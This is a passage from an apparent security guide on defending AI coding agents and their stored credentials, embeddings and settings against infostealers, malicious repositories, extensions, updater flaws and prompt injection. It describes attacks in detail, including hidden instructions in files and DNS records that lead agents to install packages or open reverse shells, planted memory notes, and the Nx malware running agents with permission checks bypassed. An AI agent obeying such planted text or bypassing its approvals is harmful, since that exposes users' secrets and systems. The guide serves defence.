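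Quantization looks better in the table and makes the index four times smaller. However, Seputis and colleagues tested it only against a Vec2Text model trained on full-precision vectors, and an attacker could train on quantized ones instead. Quantization is worth turning on if the search tool offers it, but the company should still protect the index as if it contained the documents.

Local differential privacy adds noise to meet a formal privacy guarantee, and a smaller ε means more noise. Chen and colleagues conclude that no defence they tried was effective, but their results for this one are more encouraging. With ε at 12 or less, ALGEN did about as well as on random vectors, and at 12 the vectors remained nearly as useful for classification. They didn't test search, which may tolerate less noise. Kim and colleagues found that Zero2Text often survived this kind of defence, but their strongest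 noise was much weaker, corresponding to an ε of 384 for a vector with 1,536 components.

Secretly transforming the vectors adds little protection. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out that an attacker can undo a secret scaling factor by rescaling every vector to length 1. Shuffling the components reduced ALGEN's score for an OpenAI model only from 38.2 to 33.9, because ALGEN can fit its matrix W to reverse a fixed rearrangement.

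A team testing any of these defences should first run the attack on unprotected vectors. *Protection Is Not One Event* notes that a recovery rate near zero is little evidence of protection if the attack also fails without the defence.

### Restricting access to the files

Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the same access controls and retention rules as the text they came from. For a mixed index, this means following the rules for the most sensitive document in it.

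Encrypting the index or the logs protects the data in stolen backups but, like full-disk encryption, does much less against malware running as the user. The search tool has to decrypt the index to use it, so the key must be available to a program with the user's rights. Malware with the same rights can usually get the key from the same place, or query the search tool, which decrypts the index itself. Releasing the key only after a fingerprint or PIN check is better, though the data is still exposed while the tool has it unlocked.

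Running the search tool under a separate account gives stronger protection. If only that account can read the index, malware running as the developer can't copy the files. The malware can still send queries, but at four passages per answer, copying 10,000 passages takes at least 2,500 queries, which the tool can limit and record. The same approach can protect an agent's session logs, but the agent then needs explicit access to each project folder, and developers can't easily open their own logs. The main drawback is the time needed to set this up and support it, which none of these studies measured.

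### Keeping less data

Reducing Claude Code's 30-day limit for session logs to seven days would remove about three quarters of the logs a thief could take in a single visit, if the developer uses the agent equally every day. It wouldn't help against malware that stays on the laptop and copies each new log. The developer could no longer return to older sessions, and investigators would lose evidence. A company that already collects logs centrally for monitoring can delete the local copies sooner, but its central store holds the same secrets and needs at least as much protection.

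Automatic deletion misses some data, so someone has to review memory files by hand, and an index may need rebuilding after a document is deleted. Backups of memory files and indexes need their own limit on how long they are kept.

For the most sensitive documents, the best protection is to leave their folders out of the index. A thief then can't get the documents' text or vectors from the search tool, even if inversion methods improve. The drawback is that the tool can't answer questions about those documents. If the tool has already indexed the folder, the company has to remove the old entries and rebuild the index. The agent also needs a rule that blocks it from reading the folder, because otherwise it can open a file directly and copy the contents into its session log.

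## Protecting the credentials an agent can use

An agent needs credentials even if the company keeps sensitive documents out of its reach. Claude Code needs a token for its model provider, and if the developer connects it to a ticket system, a code repository and a cloud account, it needs a credential for each of those too. Anyone who steals these credentials can access the services directly, without going through the laptop.

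### Where the secrets lie

In the table below, "malware" means any program that runs with the user's rights, including a malicious MCP server or code from a pickle file. "Hidden instructions" means indirect prompt injection.

| Place | Who can reach the secret | What it typically opens |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files, such as `.claude\.credentials.json` | Malware; hidden instructions, if the agent may read the file | The account with the model provider, and some MCP servers |
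| Environment variables | Malware; hidden instructions, if the agent may run commands | Cloud accounts, databases, model services |
| MCP definitions, such as `.mcp.json` | Malware; hidden instructions; anyone with access to a shared repository | Ticket systems, source code, chat |
| System key store | Malware, through the operating system and sometimes after a prompt | Whatever the user's programs have saved there |
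| Browser sessions | Malware that can decrypt them; an agent that controls the browser can use them without seeing them | Every site where the user is signed in |
| Process memory | Malware, if the system lets it read other processes; anyone who gets a memory snapshot | The tokens in use at that moment |

A web page or another device on the network would need a flaw such as the one that leaked Ollama's memory.

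Moving a key from a file to an environment variable, as developers often do, gives it limited protection because programs normally pass their environment variables to the programs they start. When the agent runs `npm install`, for example, the installation scripts receive the key too.

### What the OpenClaw thief took

In February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealers, reported that one had copied an OpenClaw user's files. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can work with a user's files, email and messaging applications.

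One of the files, `openclaw.json`, contained the gateway token, which a program presents when it sends the agent a request. An attacker with the token could connect to the agent from another computer, but only if the agent's port was exposed. SC Media's *Infostealer exfiltrates sensitive OpenClaw files* gives the port as 18789. According to Hudson Rock, an attacker could also impersonate the user's client in requests to the gateway.

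Another file, `device.json`, contained the private key that identifies the user's device to OpenClaw. An attacker with this key could sign messages as that device, which might be enough to pass OpenClaw's "Safe Device" checks and reach encrypted logs or paired cloud services.

The malware also took `soul.md`, which tells the agent how to behave, and the memory files `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md`. Hudson Rock thought the memory files probably contained daily logs, private messages and calendar entries.

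Hudson Rock observed the theft and the contents of some of the files. Its account of what an attacker could do with them is a projection, partly produced by the company's own AI system, which concluded that the files could lead to a complete takeover of the victim's digital identity. Hudson Rock didn't report that anyone had used the token or the key, or that the victim's port was open.

The malware was not built specifically for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's chief technology officer, Alon Gal, told The Hacker News (2026) that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an off-the-shelf stealer that has existed since 2018. It used a general routine that copies files with certain extensions or from certain folders. Accounts differ on why OpenClaw's folder matched. Hudson Rock gives `.openclaw` as an example of a folder name on the malware's list, which would mean someone had already added the agent as a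 target. Cybersecurity Help's *Infostealer malware targets OpenClaw AI agent files in first documented attack* says the routine searched for words such as "token" and "private key". If so, the same routine could steal tokens and keys from any agent that keeps them in plain files.

### Infostealers that now look for agents

Hudson Rock predicted that criminals would soon write malware modules specifically to target agents, and within months they did. On 27 May, *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026) described a stealer that spread through fake download pages and took API keys from the coding assistants Cline and Continue. Vincent and Rousseau called it the first stealer built for this purpose.

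SOCRadar's *Cracking Kynx* analyses a stealer compiled a week later, on 3 June. The stealer's "DevGrabber" module copies stored data from eight developer tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot.

The security company Symantec found a similar change in Aoki, a stealer whose earlier versions ignored AI tools. According to *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026), the newest version takes `.claude.json`, Codex's `config.toml` and `.env` files, and tokens for Copilot, Cursor and Gemini. A week later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s’intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero, 2026) reported that Check Point had discovered a stealer called Aokigahara with similar targets. The two may well be the same malware.

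Rubín explains in *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* that many stealers download their list of target files from the operator. The operator can therefore target an agent without a new module by adding the agent's folder to the list, and computers already infected will start sending those files. A defender who watches only for new malware samples would miss the change. Rubín's team saw agent data appear in another stealer's collection rules almost every day.

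### How many credentials thieves have

Nobody has published a reliable count of stolen agent credentials. The large totals mostly cover AI accounts in general. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) counts more than 3.1 million stolen records for OpenAI in 2025, but this includes ordinary ChatGPT logins. SpyCloud, which collects stolen data from criminal markets, reports 6.2 million credentials or cookies tied to AI tools, but it doesn't count agents separately either.

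Okta, which sells sign-in services, gives more detail about a smaller set of data, which came from 5,871 infected computers and which someone released on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data contained 561 browser tokens for Anthropic from 404 of the computers, and 164 of these tokens had not expired. It also contained 32 tokens for Cursor, of which 16 had not expired. Okta also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

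Okta concludes that most of the infected computers had AI-related session tokens. This conclusion depends on counting Google sign-ins, which it found on 4,144 computers. Those sign-ins give access to all of Google's services, not only its AI ones. An unexpired token may also fail if the user has signed out or the service has blocked it. The 24 working keys are better evidence of immediate risk, but the data doesn't show how many of them an agent had used.

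Stolen access has already cost users money. Okta cites a stolen API key that cost an AI testing organisation $600,000 in credits. Arntz (2026) reports in *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* that Anthropic told some users a criminal had stolen their login sessions with common infostealers and used up their allowance. Anthropic signed out the stolen sessions and removed the users' payment cards. It had no reason to think the malware came through Claude.

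### What a system key store protects

A key store encrypts secrets and releases them through the operating system. The routine that took the OpenClaw files would get only encrypted data from a key store, but a program running as the user can have the operating system decrypt the secrets, as the agent does.

Windows applications can use the Data Protection API (DPAPI) to encrypt data with keys tied to the user's account. Any program running under that account can normally use DPAPI to decrypt the data, because Windows doesn't check which program made the request and usually doesn't prompt the user. SOCRadar found that Kynx relies on this when it copies an encrypted cookie file from the game platform Roblox, then runs a hidden PowerShell command that uses DPAPI to decrypt the file as the current user.

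Each item in the standard macOS login keychain has a list of applications that may read it. If another program tries to read it, macOS asks the user for permission and may require a password. The user can refuse, but malware can first capture the password with a fake prompt and then use it to unlock the keychain. Since late 2025, Microsoft has observed campaigns in which information-stealing malware used macOS's own utilities and AppleScript to take secrets from keychains and developer tools.

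| Attack | Windows DPAPI | macOS login keychain |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies only the encrypted file | Protects the secret | Protects the secret |
| An unfamiliar program running as the user asks for the secret | Normally releases it without a prompt | Normally asks the user |
| Malware also has the user's password | Little protection | Little protection |

The keychain's check doesn't protect a token from malware that can run an application on the approved list. If an agent saves its token through Apple's `security` command-line tool, macOS normally adds that tool to the list, and malware can run it too. A security team can test for this by requesting the agent's keychain item from a new, harmless script. If no prompt appears, the keychain protects that token against file theft but not against malware.

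In 2024, Google introduced a similar check for browser data on Windows, called App-Bound Encryption, which is meant to release Chrome's secrets only to Chrome. Okta notes that stealer developers quickly found ways around it, and Kynx downloads a tool to bypass it.

Key stores are still worth using because many thefts involve simply copying files. Some tools need the right setting to use one. According to IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026), GitLab's command-line tool writes its token to a plain file unless the user adds the `--use-keyring` option, while GitHub's does so only when no key store is available.

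### Making a stolen secret less useful

Since malware can get past a key store, a company also has to limit what an attacker can do with a stolen secret. The table compares how well five measures work against a thief who has only a copy of the files, malware that is still on the laptop, and an agent that follows hidden instructions.

| Measure | Thief with a copy | Malware on the laptop | Hijacked agent | Main cost |
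|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived token | Has little time to use it | Can take each new token | No effect | Frequent renewal |
| Device-bound token | Can't use it elsewhere | Can use it on the laptop | No effect | Services have to support it |
| Broker | Doesn't get the service's secret | Can send requests through the broker | Can misuse the service but not reveal its secret | A server that holds many secrets |
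| Separate identity for the agent | Gets the agent's rights, not the employee's | May find the employee's credentials too | Has only the agent's rights | More accounts to manage |
| Narrow scope | Can do less | Can do less | Can do less | Some legitimate tasks fail |

Short-lived access tokens usually come with a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that a program exchanges for new access tokens so the user doesn't have to sign in every hour. A stolen refresh token can greatly extend a thief's access. IntelFusions reports that temporary AWS credentials last 1 to 12 hours, but AWS's sign-on cache holds tokens that typically last up to 90 days and can be used to get new credentials. Google Cloud's refresh tokens generally work until an administrator revokes them.

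A device-bound token is useless without a private key that stays on the laptop. The laptop registers the matching public key with the service, then signs each request or renewal to show that it still has the private key. Okta recommends one form of this, Demonstrating Proof-of-Possession, for agents and other applications. Chrome supports Device Bound Session Credentials for browser sessions, but each website must also add support.

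The private key has to be stored where malware can't copy it, preferably in the laptop's security chip. OpenClaw kept its device key in an ordinary file in the same folder as the gateway token, so the thief got both.

A broker is a separate program that holds a secret and uses it to make requests for the agent. If the agent asks for the open tickets in one project, for example, the broker checks the request, sends it to the ticket system with that system's token and returns the answer. The token therefore never appears in the agent's configuration, memory or session log. The broker must send each secret only to a preset address, or a hijacked agent could ask it to send the token to an attacker's server. It also shouldn't run under the user's account, because malware running under that account could then read the broker's files.

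A broker keeps many secrets in one place. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* points out that a LiteLLM proxy, a server that passes requests to different models, can hold keys for every model provider it uses. An attacker who breaks into the proxy gets all of those keys, and if the proxy fails, every agent that uses it stops working. The laptop also needs a credential for the broker, though this can be short-lived and is useless anywhere else.

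Giving an agent its own account lets a company revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee, and see in the service's logs which of them acted. These accounts need as much attention as employees' accounts. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* describes an extortion group that consistently targets service accounts and similar identities. In some cases, one account with too many rights, or one exposed file, let the group list all of an organisation's secrets.

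Narrow scopes are probably the best place to start, because they are the only measure in the table that limits all three attackers no matter whose account the agent uses. For example, an agent that summarises tickets can use a token that reads one project and can't change anything. A spending cap on a model key limits the bill if the key is stolen. Developers will sometimes need more access than the token allows, so there has to be a quick way to get it. Otherwise they will request broad tokens in advance.

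Restricting a key to the company's network addresses can also stop a thief from using it elsewhere. Remote staff then have to connect through the company's network, and malware can still send requests from the laptop.

### An exposure window

Suppose malware copies a developer's files, nobody notices the theft, and someone buys the stolen data three days later. One file contains an API key valid for 90 days, and another contains an access token valid for one hour.

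If the key was new when the malware copied it, the buyer can use it for another 87 days. On average, the key will be older. Let L be a secret's lifetime and d the delay before the thief uses it. If the theft happens at a random point in the secret's life, the chance that it still works is:

P = 1 − d/L if d < L, and 0 otherwise

The chance that the key still works when the buyer sees it is 1 − 3/90, or about 97%. If it still works, it has 43.5 days left on average. The one-hour token will have expired long before the buyer sees it.

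If malware steals a one-hour token and someone uses it ten minutes later, there is an 83% chance (1 − 10/60) that it still works. A token that still works then has 25 minutes left on average, which is enough time to copy a small code repository or create a new key. SOCRadar reports that the time between theft and use is often only hours, so some thieves will be too late to use a one-hour token, but a company can't rely on this delay.

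If the malware also takes a refresh token that is valid for 90 days, the one-hour token loses most of its advantage. The buyer exchanges the refresh token for a new one-hour token on day three and repeats this whenever the token expires. The chance of success is about 97%, with an average of 43.5 days left, the same as for the API key. If the refresh token never expires, access lasts until someone revokes it. Theft of both tokens is realistic, since Rubín lists access and refresh tokens among the data that agents may store in local files.

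Some services replace the refresh token each time a program uses it and reject the old one. If the developer's agent has renewed its access during the three days, the buyer's copy no longer works. If the laptop was switched off, the buyer's copy works and the developer's fails the next time the agent starts, so an unexpected request to sign in again can be a sign of theft. A service that detects both copies in use can cancel the whole session. Device binding helps more, because the buyer can't use the refresh token without the laptop's private key.

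None of this removes malware from the laptop. While the malware is running, it can copy each new token as it arrives or use the agent to search for more secrets.

### Revoking access after a theft

SOCRadar recommends isolating and cleaning the infected computer before replacing credentials, because active malware will steal the new ones too. This is good advice for issuing new credentials, but there is no reason to leave the old ones working during a clean-up that may take days. A security team can revoke them from another computer as soon as it has disconnected the laptop. A reasonable order is:

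1. Disconnect the laptop from the network. The developer shouldn't sign in to anything from it, even to change a password.
2. From a clean computer, suspend the developer's main sign-in account and end all its sessions. Otherwise a thief with a live session could create new keys while the team deletes the old ones.
3. Revoke refresh tokens and long-lived keys, starting with those that can create other credentials or change important systems. Cloud and source-code access usually come first, then MCP connections and model keys.
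4. Remove anything the thief may have added, such as new API keys, approved applications or paired devices. IntelFusions notes that certain stolen GitLab tokens let an attacker register a rogue runner, a machine that receives the company's build jobs. Such a machine could remain registered after the team revokes the token.
5. Search a copy of the agent's session logs and memory files for other secrets, and replace any that still work.
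6. Reinstall the laptop, then issue new credentials with narrower scopes and shorter lifetimes where possible.

If the credentials were stolen from an employee's home computer, the company may not be able to disconnect that computer. The company can still revoke the old access at once, but the employee shouldn't use company accounts on the computer until someone has cleaned it.

When a laptop is infected, a list of each agent's credentials and the services they give access to saves a lot of time. Without one, the team has to reconstruct it from the configuration files and logs on that laptop.

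Changing a password may not end existing sessions and often has no effect on API keys. Signing out on the laptop may not revoke a token either, because the program may delete only its own copy. The team therefore has to check with the service that the old credentials no longer work.

The most direct way to check that a credential has been revoked is to send a harmless request with it, such as one that asks for the account's name. The team can do this from an isolated test computer, before and after the revocation. If the request works before and fails after, the service has rejected the credential. Without the earlier success, a failure might only mean that the test itself is wrong. If the earlier test would delay an urgent revocation, the team should skip it and can use a new test credential of the same type to show that the request works.

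Access tokens need a second test. Okta explains that some services accept a signed token without checking a central database each time. In that case, revoking the refresh token stops renewals, but an access token the thief already has may work until it expires. If the token lasts an hour, the team should repeat the test after an hour. Temporary AWS credentials can last up to 12 hours, so the team may need to block the account's permissions in the meantime.

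The team should test the refresh token separately by trying to exchange it for a new access token. If the exchange succeeds, the revocation has failed, and the team also has to revoke the new access token.

Finally, the team should read each service's access log from the estimated time of the theft onward and keep watching it for a few weeks. A successful request after the last old token should have expired means the thief still has access, possibly through a key created during the theft.

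## Preventing an attacker from taking over a running agent

Revoking a stolen credential stops a thief who works from another computer. It does little against an attacker who controls the agent, because the agent will use whatever new credential the company issues. An attacker can take control by hiding instructions in something the agent reads, adding settings to a code repository, publishing a malicious add-on, connecting to a port on the laptop or tampering with a software update. Hidden instructions work only if the model follows them, but the other methods can work even if the model never makes a mistake, so a better model won't stop them.

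### Hidden instructions and the confused deputy

Indirect prompt injection is possible because the model receives a single text containing both the user's request and the contents of any file the agent reads. Developers train models to treat file contents as information rather than instructions, but the training isn't fully reliable, and a well-written instruction in a file can look like part of the task.

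*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a case that the security company Forever Security published on 22 October. Someone had placed a Markdown file (plain text with simple formatting) in a Downloads folder, with instructions meant to make Codex install a malicious package. The attack works only if Codex reads the file, the model follows the instructions and the harness allows the installation. Deleting the file and blocking the package stops this attack, but no update can remove the general problem while agents read and act on text from strangers.

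Scanning the files an agent will read won't prevent every takeover either. Udinmwen (2026), in *Agentic AI tools now need real safeguards against this kind of indirection*, reports a test in which researchers gave Claude Code a repository with no malicious code. They had hidden the attack in a DNS record, which normally holds details about a domain name. Claude Code ran the attack while trying to fix an error. This opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets someone else run commands on the laptop.

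Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote it. An agent has the same weakness. The developer has permission to read the SSH keys on the laptop, so the operating system lets the agent read them too. The system checks which account made the request, but it cannot tell whether the developer or a stranger's text prompted it.

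Hardy's compiler could have checked whether the user had the right to write to the named file. An agent's harness can't easily do the same, because it has no record of which sentence in the conversation led to a tool call. Limiting what the agent can do while it handles untrusted text is more dependable than checking each call. To steal a secret this way, an attacker needs the agent to read the attacker's text, reach the secret and send it somewhere. Blocking any one of these steps prevents the theft, though the agent could still delete files or damage code. An attacker can also insert instructions through an altered chat template, but must first change the model file.

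### Settings that arrive with a repository

A repository can contain agent settings as well as code. This is convenient for teams, since everyone who clones the project gets the same tools, but a stranger's repository can also configure the agent.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes CVE-2025-59536, a vulnerability in Claude Code. A project's `.mcp.json` file lists MCP servers and the commands that start them. Claude Code was supposed to ask the user before running those commands, but another file in the same repository, `.claude/settings.json`, could approve the servers in advance. In the researchers' test, the command opened a calculator before anyone had answered the trust prompt. An attacker could have opened a reverse shell instead.

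The attack worked only if a developer started a vulnerable version of Claude Code in the cloned folder. Anthropic fixed the flaw on 22 September 2025. Claude Code now waits for the user's approval even if the repository's settings mark the servers as approved.

Donenfeld and Vanunu also reported a problem with hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at fixed points, such as the start of a session. Once a user agreed to trust the folder, a hook from the repository ran without asking again. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning, added in version 1.0.87 according to The Hacker News (2026). A third flaw let a repository change the address of the model service, so Claude Code sent the user's API key to an attacker's server before the user answered the trust question. Anthropic fixed this in December 2025 by delaying all network requests until the user agrees.

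These fixes give the user a real choice, but they offer limited protection to a developer who always clicks "yes". It is safer to look at `.claude`, `.mcp.json` and `.vscode` in a text viewer before starting an agent in an unfamiliar project. Reviewers should also read changes to these files as carefully as code, because an attacker can include a malicious change in an otherwise useful contribution.

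### Malicious skills, extensions and MCP servers

A user can also install the attacker's software. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) mentions that researchers found more than 1,000 malicious skills in ClawHub, the community marketplace for OpenClaw. The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools and productivity add-ons but installed infostealers and backdoors. This attack works on any user who installs one of the skills, even if OpenClaw itself has no flaw. The malware runs separately from the skill, so the company has to treat the laptop as infected even after removing the skill.

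MCP servers that run on the laptop carry a similar risk. A remote server can't run code on the laptop by itself, but its answers enter the agent's conversation and can contain hidden instructions.

Choosing a well-known add-on reduces the risk but does not remove it. On 29 October 2026, the marketplace of the code editor Cursor offered a tampered copy of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (Hall, 2026) explains that extensions run with the permissions of the editor and its user, and that this one installed a backdoor designed to survive a restart. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension also collected information about the computer and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, which would let the attacker connect back to the computer.

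Cursor's notice lists the Windows and macOS builds of versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 as affected, and Hall also found setup code for Linux. Only people who installed or updated the extension from Cursor's marketplace during those hours were at risk. They had done nothing unusual, and the extension's name was correct.

A company could have avoided this attack by waiting two days before installing new versions of add-ons. This wait also delays security fixes, so the company needs a way to approve urgent updates sooner. It can also offer developers its own list of approved skills, extensions and MCP servers, with a fixed version of each.

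### A web page that reaches the agent's port

OpenClaw's gateway, the part that receives requests for the agent, listens by default only to programs on the same computer. Oasis Security found that any website the user visited could still take it over. The attack had four steps:

1. A script on the page opened a WebSocket, a type of connection that browsers allow between a website and a local port.
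2. The script guessed the gateway's password hundreds of times a second. OpenClaw neither limited nor logged failed guesses from the same computer.
3. With the right password, the script registered itself as a trusted device. OpenClaw approved local devices without asking the user.
4. The script could then give the agent orders and read its settings and logs.

The attack worked only if the victim was running OpenClaw with a guessable password and opened a malicious page. At 500 guesses a second, an attacker can try a list of 100,000 passwords in less than three and a half minutes. A long random token, which OpenClaw also supports, would have been impossible to guess in practice.

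OpenClaw's developers released a fix within 24 hours, in version 2026.2.25. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* describes the same weakness in earlier versions.

A flaw from a few weeks earlier, CVE-2026-25253, required no guessing. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) explains that a malicious link could make OpenClaw's control page send its gateway token to the attacker. A script in the victim's browser could then use the token on the local port. An attacker who already had a token, like the infostealer's operator in the previous section, could therefore have used it on a vulnerable laptop even if the laptop had no port open to the internet. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* gives 2026.1.29 as the fixed version.

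OpenClaw's approval prompts and container worked as designed, but the token that controlled the agent also let the attacker turn off the prompts and run commands outside the container. A company should keep the settings for such protections where neither the agent nor its ordinary token can change them.

If a user opens the port to the network, for example to control the agent from a phone, anyone on the same Wi-Fi can also try to guess the agent's credentials. An agent that needs a port should check which website a connection comes from, limit failed login attempts from every address and ask the user before trusting a new device.

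### The updater in Ollama for Windows

Ollama for Windows downloads and installs new versions automatically unless the user turns this off. Its updater didn't check the publisher's signature on an installer (CVE-2026-42248), so it would run a substitute. It also used text from the server's response to decide where to save the file (CVE-2026-42249), so a malicious server could place a program in another folder.

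The two flaws are worse together, according to The Hacker News. If an attacker exploits only the missing signature check, their installer runs once, and the next genuine update overwrites it. Exploiting both flaws lets the attacker put a program in the Windows Startup folder, where it runs at every login until someone deletes it.

To exploit either flaw, the attacker has to control the response that Ollama receives. Hartmann (2026) considers this well within reach on hotel or conference Wi-Fi (*Three Ollama CVEs in One Week*). But Bartłomiej Dmitruk of Striga, which found the flaws, told Help Net Security that intercepting the response on the network also requires a forged certificate (*Unpatched flaws turn Ollama’s auto-updater into a persistent RCE vector, researchers say*). A stranger on the same Wi-Fi probably couldn't do it alone. Malware on the laptop could redirect the updater but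 would gain little, because it can already write to the Startup folder. A break-in at Ollama's update server would be less likely but could affect far more people.

Sources disagree on which versions are vulnerable, mainly because they checked different releases.

| Source | Vulnerable versions | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| CERT Polska (2026), 29 April | 0.12.10 to 0.17.5 | Confirmed versions only; later ones untested |
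| Striga, in early May | 0.12.10 to 0.22.0 | A check of the code in every release |
| Hartmann, 12 May | 0.12.10 to 0.23.2 | The last release before the fix |

Hartmann's range is the one to use. Ollama added the fix to its code on 11 May, and the release notes in repo1.dso.mil's *Update dependency ollama/ollama to v0.24.0* list the same change under version 0.23.3. The updater now accepts an installer only if it has a valid signature from Ollama Inc., and it does not save files outside its own folder. Both flaws are therefore patched from version 0.23.3 onward. Ollama had reached version 0.40.17 by November 2026, according to Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026).

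The public database entries for this vulnerability are out of date. OSV's *CVE-2026-42249* (2026), last changed in July, still ends the affected range at 0.17.5, and NVD's *CVE-2026-42249 Detail* lists no fixed version. A scanner that relies on OSV's range could report a laptop running version 0.20 as safe.

A company should install the new version by hand on any laptop that has an affected one, because the old updater can't check what it downloads. This applies especially to companies that moved to Ollama 0.17.1 to fix the memory leak. According to the release notes, that version doesn't update itself to 0.17.4, so some laptops may still be on it. Until a laptop is updated, turning off "Auto-download updates" blocks the attack. The company should also check the Startup folder for unfamiliar programs.

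### How control survives a restart

Closing a hijacked agent ends the conversation but may leave the attacker's changes on disk. For example, text on a web page could cause the agent to write in `MEMORY.md` that the project requires running a certain script before every task. When the developer starts a new session the next day, the page is gone, but the model reads the sentence as one of its own notes.

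A planted memory works only when the model follows it. A hook is more reliable for the attacker because the harness runs it at every start, whatever the model does. A changed permission setting also persists across restarts.

SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm that put the same dropper (a small program that installs other malware) in seven configuration files for Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor, VS Code and three package managers. Anyone who missed one of the files while cleaning up would restart the malware by opening the project or installing its packages. If that file is in a shared repository, colleagues get it too.

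After a suspected hijack, the security team should compare the agent's memory and settings with a known good copy before anyone restarts it. The check has to cover the user's profile, every project the agent opened and the shared repositories. Reinstalling a laptop doesn't make it clean if the developer then restores the old `.claude` folder from a backup.

Settings are easier to protect than memory. A company can keep the important settings in a file that only administrators can change. An agent's memory is useful only if the agent can write to it, so the practical option is to show the user each new entry or keep a history of changes.

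### What the Nx malware got from installed agents

Malware can also start an agent that the user has already installed. This happened in August 2025, when attackers compromised Nx, a popular tool for building software. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity* that the attackers stole the project's publishing token and released malicious packages for four hours.

The malware collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and environment variables by itself. It then looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It started any it found with permission checks bypassed and told them to list files that might contain secrets or other useful information. It published what it found in public repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts.

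Two security companies, Wiz (*s1ngularity's Aftermath*) and GitGuardian (2025), used different data sets to measure the damage. GitGuardian searches public code for leaked secrets.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Direct victims | More than 1,700 users | 1,079 repositories with at least one secret |
| Distinct secrets leaked | More than 2,000 | 2,349 |
| Victims with an AI command-line tool | About 50% | 33% |
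| Private repositories later made public | More than 6,700 | 10,767 |

The agents added little to the harm, most of which came from tokens that the malware took without any AI. GitGuardian found that 95 of 366 targeted systems (26%) produced the requested list of files. Wiz estimated that the AI step led to stolen data in under a quarter of cases, and found fewer than 100 distinct valid secrets in the more than 20,000 files it examined.

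Wiz gives several reasons for the failures. Claude refused the task in almost a quarter of its runs. Gemini's default limits on which folders it could search stopped almost a quarter of its runs. Some agents had no working login or credit. Many searched only the folder that contained Nx, where they found 14 or 15 harmless files.

A company shouldn't rely on refusals to stop the next attack. The attackers tried at least three prompts during the campaign, and one made refusals more common by mentioning penetration testing. A better prompt might make them less common. The folder limits are a sounder defence because they don't depend on how the attacker words the request.

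### Permission bypass and approval by habit

Permission bypass removes the last check on the model's decisions before they are carried out on the laptop. The only protection left is the model's judgement, which hidden instructions are meant to influence. The next section reports how often permission bypass appears in security alerts.

The Nx malware needed the option that bypasses approval prompts because nobody was there to answer them. Without that option, an agent started in the background would have stopped at the first command that required approval. Some of the attacks on Claude failed because the user had to approve the bypass option first. Prompts provide this protection even to users who accept every one, as long as they haven't already turned prompts off.

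Approval protects less when the user is at the keyboard. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day, reads one in ten carefully and recognises half of the malicious commands among those. The developer has a 5% chance of catching an attack that needs one approval (0.1 × 0.5), and about a 14% chance if it needs three (1 − 0.95^3), assuming each prompt is judged independently. If the company approved routine commands in advance, and the developer got ten prompts a day and read them all carefully, the chance of catching an attack that needs one approval would rise to 50%.

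These numbers are invented to illustrate why fewer prompts can be safer. The example works only if the remaining prompts include the dangerous ones. Even a careful user may approve an `npm install` of a malicious package, because the prompt shows the command but not everything it will do.

Approval prompts are most useful for rare actions with obvious consequences, such as sending an email, publishing a package or reading a folder outside the project. Some products, covered in a later section, check each action automatically instead.

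### What each confinement lets through

Confinement limits the damage when the model follows a bad instruction and the user doesn't notice. An operating-system sandbox restricts what a process and the programs it starts can do, such as which folders they can read. A container gives a program its own file system, but the program still shares the core of the operating system, the kernel, with other programs. A virtual machine has its own kernel.

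| Confinement | What it stops | What it still lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | Commands the user refuses; unattended runs | Commands the user accepts, and everything they do |
| Command allowlist | Commands that aren't on the list | Harmful uses of listed commands |
| Operating-system sandbox | Access to files and addresses outside its rules | Changes to the project; use of any secret or address the rules allow |
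| Container | Access to files outside the container | Shared folders and tokens; network traffic; attacks on the kernel |
| Virtual machine | The same, and most attacks on the laptop's kernel | Shared folders and tokens; network traffic |
| Outbound network limits | Connections to unlisted addresses | Local damage; uploads through listed services |

For coding agents, a command allowlist is weaker than it looks. The list has to include the project's test command, which runs whatever code is in the tests. An attacker who can change a test file can therefore run almost anything without adding a command to the list.

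Limits on outbound traffic have a similar gap, because stolen data can leave through addresses the company allows. The Nx malware uploaded the data it stole to GitHub, which most development teams have to allow. An attacker could also use the model provider's address. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that an API key lets its holder upload files to shared storage at Anthropic, so an attacker could give the agent their own key and have it upload files there. A company can prevent this by sending model requests through a broker that accepts only the company's account.

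Containers and virtual machines protect only what stays outside them. A developer who shares the whole home folder with a container so that the agent can find its settings also shares the SSH keys stored there. Hooks and local MCP servers also need to run inside the container or virtual machine, because they keep the user's full rights if the harness starts them outside it.

There is little measured evidence of how well these methods work against real attacks on agents, so the comparison in the table is based mostly on how each method works. Some of the best available evidence is the failed Gemini runs in the Nx attack, which involved a simple folder limit that the attackers apparently hadn't planned for.

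### Fixing one bug under three confinements

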